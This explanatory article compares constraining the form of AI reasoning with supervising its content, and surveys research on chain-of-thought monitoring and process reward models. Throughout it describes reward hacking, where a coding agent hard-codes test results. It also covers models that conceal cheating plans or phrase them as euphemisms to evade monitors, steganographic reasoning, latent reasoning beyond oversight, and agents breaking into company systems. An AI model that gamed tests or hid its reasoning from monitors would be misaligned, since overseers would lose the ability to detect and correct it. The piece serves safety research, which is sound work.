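# Constraining how AI models reason versus constraining what they conclude

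## What can be constrained in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its chain of thought, or CoT. Developers can set rules for the form of the reasoning, such as its language, structure and vocabulary, or for what the reasoning says and the answer it reaches. Both kinds of rules give people some control over systems that now work unattended for long stretches, but they affect a model in different ways, and researchers disagree about which is safer.

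Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a model that can read files, edit them and run programs) to repair a function that adds up invoices. The job counts as done when a set of automatic tests passes. The agent can repair the function, or it can notice that the tests check only three invoices and write code that recognises those three and returns the expected totals, leaving the bug in place for every other invoice. Hard-coding the totals is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

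Scores matter because reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Under an outcome reward, the grader scores only the result (here, whether the tests pass) and not the chain of thought. Training still changes the chain of thought, because some ways of writing things down lead to better results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, compares the chain of thought under such training to the network's internal activations. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to the result, so the chain of thought may contain things, such as an intent to misbehave, that would lose points if they appeared in the final answer. Under process supervision,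 the grader scores the individual steps of reasoning.

A monitor is a model or person that reads another model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's leading models, compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. With the invoice agent, a monitor of actions has to work out from the code that something is wrong, while a monitor of the chain of thought may find a sentence about returning the three expected totals. But that sentence would be there by luck, because, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains, training shapes the text to help earn reward, and the monitor later uses it for another purpose.

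### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and within a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The network can do further work on a result from its last layer only by writing text that the next pass can read, so the text serves as working memory.

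Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing out steps expands the set of problems a transformer can solve. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. A model of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a small class that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can handle. With T written steps, and internal vectors that grow only with the logarithm of the input length, such a model can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The experiments fit the theory. One task was permutation composition, which is like following a long series of shuffles of a few cups and naming the final order. Transformers that had to answer at once needed a great many layers or failed outright, while those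 that wrote out steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

Letting a model write only a few intermediate tokens adds little to what it can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each written token as a kind of recurrent state that the model can update as it goes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, then on standard assumptions in complexity theory the model still cannot decide whether a directed graph contains a route from one point to another.

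Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step, such as a token of text. They break the network into elementary operations and count those on the longest path. For Gemma 3, Google's open model family, the upper bounds run from 4,490 operations in the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 in the 27-billion one. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight operations. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, the depth instead grows in proportion to T, and the model has much less need to write out intermediate steps. Such designs allow latent reasoning, which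 is multi-step reasoning that never becomes text.

The depth argument shows that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but not that anyone can read them. For readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human writing and so tends to use words roughly as people do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into its definition of a readable step. The model must have learned the tokens from human-understandable material, and developers must not have added new outputs that lack human-understandable meanings or repurposed the tokens to carry another type of data. The definition deliberately ignores later reinforcement learning, so a model can have low depth on this measure and still write gibberish.

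Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly across open models, roughly in step with the number of layers, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But models now do far more within that depth. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may therefore be able to solve problems without written reasoning that earlier models needed it for.

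Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, that a model may need to write out some of its reasoning to reach an answer, but not the part that a monitor cares about. A model that diagnoses patients might have to convert laboratory values in writing, then let the patient's age tip the diagnosis within a single forward pass, without writing this down. Similarly, the invoice agent could need pages of reasoning to make an honest repair, but hardly any to decide to hard-code three numbers. The depth argument therefore gives the most assurance about misbehaviour that needs long planning, and little about simple tricks.

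### Where a rule can fall, and how developers impose it

A rule can constrain the form of a model's reasoning steps, their content, or the conclusion. Developers can build the rule into the architecture, include it in the training signal, or state it as an instruction. The grid below gives an example of each combination, mostly for the coding agent.

| | Architecture | Training signal | Instruction |
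|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of the steps** | The network can carry long reasoning forward only as tokens | A bonus for reasoning in the user's language | "Use only lowercase letters" |
| **Content of the steps** | The model must reason with a fixed list of concepts, and deception is not on it | A penalty when a monitor finds a plan to cheat | "Do not think about the tests" |
| **Conclusion** | The agent has no permission to edit the test files | A reward when reviewers approve the code | "Do not hard-code results" |

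A form constraint limits how the model expresses its reasoning but not what the reasoning says. The rules in the lower two rows are content constraints because they depend on what the reasoning says or concludes. An outcome reward for passing tests technically depends on the conclusion too, but almost every reasoning model is trained with a similar reward and few people object. The debate is mostly about rewards based on human approval.

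Architecture is the strongest constraint, because training cannot give a network a route for information that its design lacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, therefore recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning. Training signals are weaker because they produce tendencies, which can fail in unfamiliar situations. Instructions used to be weaker still. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their own chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them. GPT-6 Astra did much better in the company's later tests. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about the text in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. Told to think about anything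 except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This ability, called CoT controllability, makes it easier to impose a rule by instruction, but it also makes the resulting text weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Some rules are hard to classify as constraints on form or on content. A rough check is whether the model can still express every thought under the rule. An English-only rule passes, since the model can describe any plan in English. A ban on the word "cheat" technically passes, but it removes the plainest wording and encourages euphemism. A length penalty seems to constrain only form, but it fails the check when the token allowance is too short to express the thought.

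Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained small open models with three versions of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards it only if what remains is correct. A response already under the limit feels no pressure at all.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus α × |target − actual length|, where α sets how much length matters, so the model loses points for writing too little as well as too much.
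- A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. Among correct responses, the bonus falls in a straight line from +0.5 for the shortest in the group to −0.5 for the longest, multiplied by a weight. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for being brief.

These formulas penalize length without regard to content, but the more strongly they push the model to be brief, the more they restrict what it can write. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while acknowledging that a user's suggestion influenced the answer may take one sentence. That difference probably helps explain their mixed results. After training, the reasoning text predicted the model's answers to related questions significantly less well in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. The models mostly still acknowledged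 outside influence in the text, except when it was very heavily compressed.

### Four properties of reasoning text

Whether a rule helps depends on what a reader needs from the text. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer the text includes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each property from 0 to 4, on hard problems that the model under study has solved. Under its rubrics, a text can score high on one property and low on the other. A complete solution in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, has full coverage but no legibility. If the invoice agent writes only that it will now look at the function carefully, the text is easy to read but includes none of the reasoning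 behind the answer.

Faithfulness is how well the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose the agent recognises the invoice bug from its training data, settles on the known fix at once, and then writes out a full derivation that played no part in the choice. The text's coverage is complete, because a reader could reach the same fix by following it, but it is unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this post-hoc rationalisation and list two other ways for text to mislead. The tokens may give the network room to compute while the words describe something else (scaffolding), or the word choice may carry a hidden message (steganography).

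Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, so it depends on the property. If an agent leaves out most of its working but writes that it will "just return the three expected totals", its text has poor coverage but is easy to monitor for cheating. Bürger and colleagues found the opposite on a difficult diagnosis task. Among correct answers that a model could not have given without written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, but the text almost never mentioned it. The reasoning was readable and necessary, yet a monitor looking for bias would have found little sign of it.

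### The coding agent under three rules

**English only.** This rule addresses a real problem, since Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, switched to Chinese now and then whatever language the user wrote in. Under the rule, the invoice agent can still consider hard-coding the totals, write that it is considering it, and go ahead, and it gets the same reward as before. The company gains a plan that its engineers and monitors can read, but even that gain is uncertain, because a model can use euphemisms in English. In a set of tests called Impossible Coding Tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often presented a reward-hacking workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint, and an English-only rule would have accepted both.

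A monitor could read each chain of thought during training and deduct points when it finds talk of cheating. The agent's layers could still compute anything they could before. The agent could avoid the penalty by no longer hard-coding, or by continuing to hard-code and leaving the plan out of the text. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two because it depends only on what the agent writes. Leaving the plan out would also be easy here, since returning three numbers takes so little serial reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalties of this kind push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. A crude version would even punish an honest agent for writing that hard-coding would be cheating and that it will therefore fix the bug. Korbak and colleagues do see a possible benefit in supervising the reasoning steps, which might teach a model to reason in safer ways.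 For the invoice agent, that would mean learning to look for the bug first.

Rewarding code that reviewers approve places no direct limit on the agent's chain of thought. Unlike the English-only rule, it changes which code is rewarded, because reviewers will reject hard-coded totals if they spot them. But it also rewards code that only looks right, such as a table of stored totals that reviewers mistake for a harmless speed-up, and a correct repair that reviewers cannot follow may go unrewarded. Korbak and colleagues note that training the output to please people can also shift the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. If the reviewers read the chain of thought before they vote, their approval starts to depend on the reasoning steps as well.

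Each of these rules should be judged by its effects on oversight and capability. A rule preserves oversight if, for example, a monitor can still find out when the agent hard-codes the totals. It limits capability if it rules out correct solutions that the agent could otherwise have reached.

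## The case for keeping reasoning readable and leaving its content free

One policy is to require readable reasoning but never reward or punish its content. The invoice agent would earn its reward when the tests pass. A monitor would read the agent's chain of thought, but nothing it found would change the agent's score. Many supporters of this policy work at the companies that build reasoning models, and they think it gives people the most oversight for the least interference. They also admit it may not work for much longer.

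### How the idea developed

In August 2022, two years before the first reasoning models reached the public, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight". Language models had recently started doing better on logic and mathematics problems when prompted to work step by step. Lanham wanted to force models to write out their reasoning so that people could catch deception or power-seeking in it.

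The proposal had three conditions. Researchers would need tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, meaning that it produces the answer. They would need models that pass those tests, perhaps ones with fewer layers, which would have to rely more on the text. They would also need a way to oversee the reasoning, either with software that scans it and stops a bad action before it happens or by training the model on people's approval of its reasoning. Lanham warned that such training could push a model to obscure its reasoning. The later policy forbids that training but still allows scanning.

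Reasoning models made the idea more attractive. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary chatbot is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Reasoning models are trained with outcome rewards, which remove most of that pressure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the resulting chain of thought to a private space where nobody punishes the model for "thought crimes".

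Korbak and about forty co-authors argued for preserving readable reasoning in AI models in July 2025. In a talk about their paper, titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak attributes the chance to read this reasoning to luck. A decade earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, which would have left people to judge them by their behaviour alone. In a 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

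### Why leave the reasoning ungraded

Pachocki starts from a weakness in alignment training, which is meant to make a model try to do the right thing. Developers can reward actions that fit a written specification, but the model may not behave the same way in situations its training didn't cover. They can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in its training text, but enough training on very hard goals can teach it to adapt good-sounding thoughts to serve the goal. Since no satisfactory theory predicts how training will generalise, developers have to check how the trained model actually turns out. Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves, and training against the chain of thought would damage the main tool for checking.

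Pachocki argues that outcome rewards alone give a model no direct reason to conceal bad intentions in its reasoning. Suppose two attempts at the invoice repair end in identical code that returns the three stored totals, but the agent writes out its plan to fool the tests in only one of them. An outcome reward scores both the same, so training doesn't favour leaving the plan out. Penalising the written plan would give the attempt without it a higher score.

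An agent with no incentive to hide a plan still needs a reason to write it down. Supporters expect it to do so because the text is useful to it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a model cannot do the task without writing, from propensity, where it could but tends to write anyway. They trust necessity more, because a model that learns someone is watching might override a tendency. In the talk, Korbak adds that critics overstate how unfaithful reasoning is, because they often test models on tasks that don't require written reasoning.

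Pachocki's argument also concerns scale. A model can do some things when it must answer at once, and more when it can reason first. Monitoring cannot reveal how it does the things it can do at once, but the extra ability depends on the written reasoning. If most future progress comes from longer reasoning, most of the added capability will depend on text that people can read. The argument weakens if models also become much more capable without writing out their reasoning.

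Leaving the content free also protects unusual solutions. If the invoice agent traces the bug to a rounding rule no engineer suspected, by a route no engineer would have taken, an outcome reward gives it full credit, while a grader who had to approve each step might not. But companies don't leave conclusions entirely free. Pachocki describes rewarding actions that fit a "spec" or "constitution" as a core part of how developers make AI assistants. So human opinion still shapes what the model does, and the policy protects only the reasoning behind it. Conclusions are free of human approval mainly where a test or proof can show whether they are right.

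Some evidence supports the claim about incentives. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then hardly changed. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI notes that much larger ones could turn out differently. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors learned more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply, as one would expect if training shapes the replies and leaves the reasoning alone.

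Readable reasoning has also helped people investigate incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside investigators tried to reconstruct what had happened. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that they relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

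### Acting on bad thoughts without punishing them

A company that leaves the content of reasoning free can still act on what a monitor finds. The policy rules out only putting the finding into the reward. If a monitor finds the invoice agent planning to fool the tests, the company can throw away the patch, ask for another attempt, or call in an engineer. Korbak and colleagues suggest blocking a suspicious response, replacing it with a safer action or reviewing it in more depth. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, likewise describe stopping a model's default course of action when its reasoning expresses a concerning intention. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes the purpose of monitoring as stopping an agent before it does harm.

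The case for keeping a monitor's findings out of the reward is partly experimental. Korbak cites work led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI in which using a monitor as part of the reward made the model harder to monitor. Keeping the two separate also makes false alarms less harmful. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if each one only leads to one more attempt. If the monitor were part of the reward, the same false alarms would teach honest agents to avoid whatever wording triggered them.

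Acting on a finding can still influence later training. If the monitor reveals that the tests check only three invoices, the company may sensibly add more tests. But Korbak and colleagues warn that repeating such repairs over several training runs may put "evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought. Because developers close the loopholes that agents write about, the ones that keep earning reward are those that agents exploit without mentioning them.

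### What developers have to do

Hiding a model's raw reasoning from users can reduce the pressure to train it to look better, which a company will feel if its model writes something offensive or alarming in public. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from this pressure in the long term, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Users saw a summary written by a model instead. In its 2024 announcement, quoted in software developer Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI already raised the possibility of monitoring the hidden text for signs that the model was manipulating users. Willison found it frustrating to pay for reasoning that customers could not see.

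Hiding the chain of thought also keeps outsiders from checking it. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing it to users, who could report problems but would also add to the pressure to make it look safe. Davies and Bearman propose giving third parties access, which would allow outside checks without making every chain of thought public.

To keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning, developers must remove it from every transcript before scoring, because the graders are often language models that read the transcripts. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models.

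Redwood Research thinks someone checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have noticed the leak. With 8% of inputs affected, a random sample of 100 would miss it less than once in 4,000 tries. But an earlier leak at Anthropic affected under 0.01% of samples, and a check of 100 would almost certainly miss one that small. Redwood Research suggests that developers could also test for leaks automatically by changing only the chain of thought in a stored transcript and seeing whether the score changes.

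OpenAI built an automatic detector, scanned its past training, and found similar cases of accidentally grading a model's chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the mistakes had probably done little damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer still sees a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to leave out rare but alarming statements, such as a wish for power. That change might not have shown up in OpenAI's overall monitorability score.

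GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to define the rule that text should remain the bottleneck. It uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping for the sake of the model's reasoning, which is consistent with the modest depth that Pachocki reports. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes two doubts about such assurances. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argues that a limit on depth gives little protection unless it is very low. Greenblatt asks whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops later.

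One possible rule would ban architectures that allow long latent reasoning, which researchers often call "neuralese". Another would allow any architecture that passes a monitorability test. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* prefers the ban, arguing that once a company has trained a model, its staff will fight over how to interpret the test results while under heavy pressure to release it. Several researchers want companies to make the promise together. Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that the day a leading company trains an unmonitorable model at full scale would be among the darkest of the current AI era.

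Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, report it in their system cards, and use it in decisions. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. In the talk, Korbak singles out measuring monitorability and using the measurements as the two steps with no significant downsides.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of OpenAI's test suite in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Its main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Disclosure is still patchy. Davies and Bearman recommend four indicators, and they found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four.

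Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth. The figures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because a bad design is easier to abandon early. Companies would also run stress tests in which they prompt or train a model to carry out a secret side task and check whether a monitor catches it.

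The industry's own commitment is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal".

### The limits its supporters admit

Pachocki concedes that outcome-only training won't make a model write down bad tendencies that it can act on without written reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety for simple misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues expect this gap in monitoring to grow as models do more of their reasoning in their activations. It also grows as people give models more important work, where a single easy action can do serious damage. After testing Astra, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model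 lifecycle?* (2026) predicts further declines as models become more intelligent.

An AI can cause harm even when its reasoning contains nothing bad. Early readers of Lanham's proposal pointed out that an AI could run a huge industrial project without thinking about the people its side effects would kill. A monitor would then have to predict the consequences itself. Lanham replied that the proposal addressed only reasoning that people would disapprove of, and left other dangers to other methods.

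It is also becoming harder to separate private reasoning from supervised output. The policy was easiest to follow when a model reasoned, answered and stopped. Agents now write to people, other AIs and software tools while they work, and Pachocki says that developers have to supervise many of those messages. Suppose the invoice agent tells a second agent to use the stored totals. The company has good reason to penalise that message, but doing so may also change what the agent writes in private. Greenblatt suspects that this kind of spillover explains why Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that it matters more than the accidental grading. If so, a company could lose monitorability even if it never graded a chain of thought.

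*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an added stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, with no monitor involved. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor. The reward depends on what the reasoning says, so the content is no longer entirely free, but the reward doesn't favour reasoning that people approve of.

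Some people at OpenAI, including Joshua Achiam, think the whole approach is a mistake. Achiam considers chain-of-thought monitoring far too brittle to coordinate an industry around and calls strategies that depend on it "definitely doomed". Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. His reply is consistent with the position of supporters such as Korbak and colleagues, who present monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligence. They hope to use the time to study capable models while people can still read their reasoning.

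They think a developer might reasonably supervise a model's chain of thought if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that a firm promise never to supervise it could keep developers from finding methods that achieve this.

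## The case for supervising what the reasoning says

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and an outcome reward then reinforces both. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the correct option, but it mistook two facing south poles for a north pole facing a south pole, and so treated repulsion as attraction. A reward based only on the final answer would give this solution full marks. People who favour supervising the content of reasoning expect such habits to produce wrong answers on other problems, so they want to teach good reasoning directly.

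The problem is worse with the invoice agent, because the bad step itself earns the reward. A grader that read the agent's steps could give credit for reproducing the bug and tracing it to its cause. It could also mark down the decision to return three stored totals, even though the tests pass.

### Ought's argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who founded the nonprofit research lab Ought, made this case in their essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), before reasoning models existed. They observed that people often trust a result because they understand the work behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules well, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

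Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then training a system on human demonstrations of each or on human feedback. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, the system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest. People can grade each step without learning whether the supplement worked.

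Supervising a model's reasoning matters for tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, where no outcome arrives in time to train on. Where outcomes are available, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that corrupting the measurement will eventually be easier for capable systems than doing the work. They call supervising the process "safety by construction" because people understand the role of every component.

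Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, explain how process-based feedback changes a system's incentives. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can earn more by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for changing the users' preferences later. The assistant may still change their preferences by accident, but training no longer rewards it for doing so.

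Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of machine learning counts against their position. Researchers in computer vision and language began with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end, which did much better on standard benchmarks. They admit that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric.

### How a step grader works

Process supervision in practice is usually narrower than Ought's proposal. The model still writes a whole solution, and developers train a second model, called a process reward model or step grader, to judge the steps:

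1. People read solutions that the model has written, one step per line, and label each step as right or wrong. They often stop at the first wrong step.
2. The grader reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, and learns to predict the label. Its output is the probability that the step is correct.
3. Developers use the grader to select or to train. For selection, they generate many solutions to a problem, multiply the step probabilities within each solution and keep the one with the highest product. For training, they use the grader's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

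Multiplying the step probabilities lets one bad step sharply lower a solution's score. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Step labels identify where a failed solution went wrong, which a grader trained on final answers has to infer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each of T steps. This gives the model more feedback than a single score for its answer would, but also T chances to exploit a mistake in the grader.

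### The early experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right final answer, and another on worked solutions written by people. Each version then generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and a grader trained on final answers helped choose among them.

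The two versions got similar shares of final answers wrong, 16.6% for the model that practised on its own solutions and 14.8% for the imitator. Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with correct final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the first model's solutions, 4.4% of the imitator's, and 3.8% of those from a model that went on to train against a step grader. These numbers are noisy, since each rests on 200 problems and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if it counted only errors that both raters saw, and 22.8% if it counted errors that either saw.

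The experiment also had a surprising result that weakens the case for step labels. A grader trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. When the model that had learned from final answers was trained against this grader instead, its rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels.

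For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had. They mostly had people label solutions that the latest version of the grader had rated highly despite their wrong final answers. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

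The finished grader chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. In a controlled comparison of smaller graders trained on identical solutions, those with step labels did better at every dataset size. Safety methods often reduce performance somewhat, an effect known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because they considered it safer and it also worked better.

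But Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions on the grader's scores, leaving that for later work. Their experiment therefore showed how well a step grader judges solutions that haven't been optimised to get high scores from it. Reinforcement learning with the grader would optimise the solutions in that way.

### Whether good reasoning transfers

If the argument against bad reasoning is right, such reasoning should fail on unfamiliar problems. When Uesato and colleagues tried their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, all of them got 60% to 70% wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues did find a difference on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, where the step grader chose correct solutions 72.9% of the time and the outcome grader 63.8%. This is evidence that good judgement about solutions transfers to unfamiliar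 problems, but not that skill in producing solutions does.

More direct evidence comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team of models trained to judge which of two answers is better. In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the human expert preferred. O3 rejected the other answer because it broke the limit and left out the product's name. O3-mini based its choice on emojis and a heading that described the text as under 100 characters.

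Wang and colleagues broke experts' written reasons into short points and trained a judge with the reward R = R_rationale × R_outcome. R_outcome is 1 if the judge picks the answer the expert preferred and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is higher when the judge's reasons match the expert's, especially if the matching ones come first. A correct verdict with no matching reason therefore gets no reward. The judge beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. Using it to reward a second model during training also improved that model's creative writing. This is good evidence that better reasons can produce better verdicts elsewhere, at least when the model lists its reasons as part of its answer.

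### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders, and what replaced them

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* showed that a model could learn to reason very well without labels on its individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, with rules that checked only whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

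DeepSeek had tried step graders and gave three reasons for not using them. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Models label the steps poorly, and people can't label them at the necessary scale. And once a learned grader supplies the reward, the model "inevitably" learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek still thought step graders were good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

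Ten months later the company was grading reasoning again. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them valid. A proof also has no final number to check. The team trained a verifier to score whole proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, so they didn't have to define a step. Mathematicians supplied the scores at first, but in the last two rounds of training the scores came from repeated checks by the model.

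The verifier could cheat too, by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They also made the proof-writing model assess its own work, with the reward

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons),

provided that the response follows the required format. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. A rigorous proof that the model correctly recognises as rigorous earns 1. With heavy computation at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

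*BioPRM* (2026) extends step grading to laboratory protocols in biology. *VeriGate* (2026) largely accepts DeepSeek's complaint about reward hacking and warns against using learned graders as the main reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the main reward on the outcome and uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions. It subtracts the wrong solutions' average step score from each one's score. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their bonuses become +0.3, 0 and −0.3, so fluent but wrong reasoning gains nothing on average.

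Another response is to replace the learned grader with a program wherever possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against a declared specification of what the step takes in and returns. If a model rewards a coding agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code, the agent can earn that reward by running the same test several times and fixing nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds programs that look for this repetition. They can subtract a point but never add one, so the agent can't earn extra reward from them.

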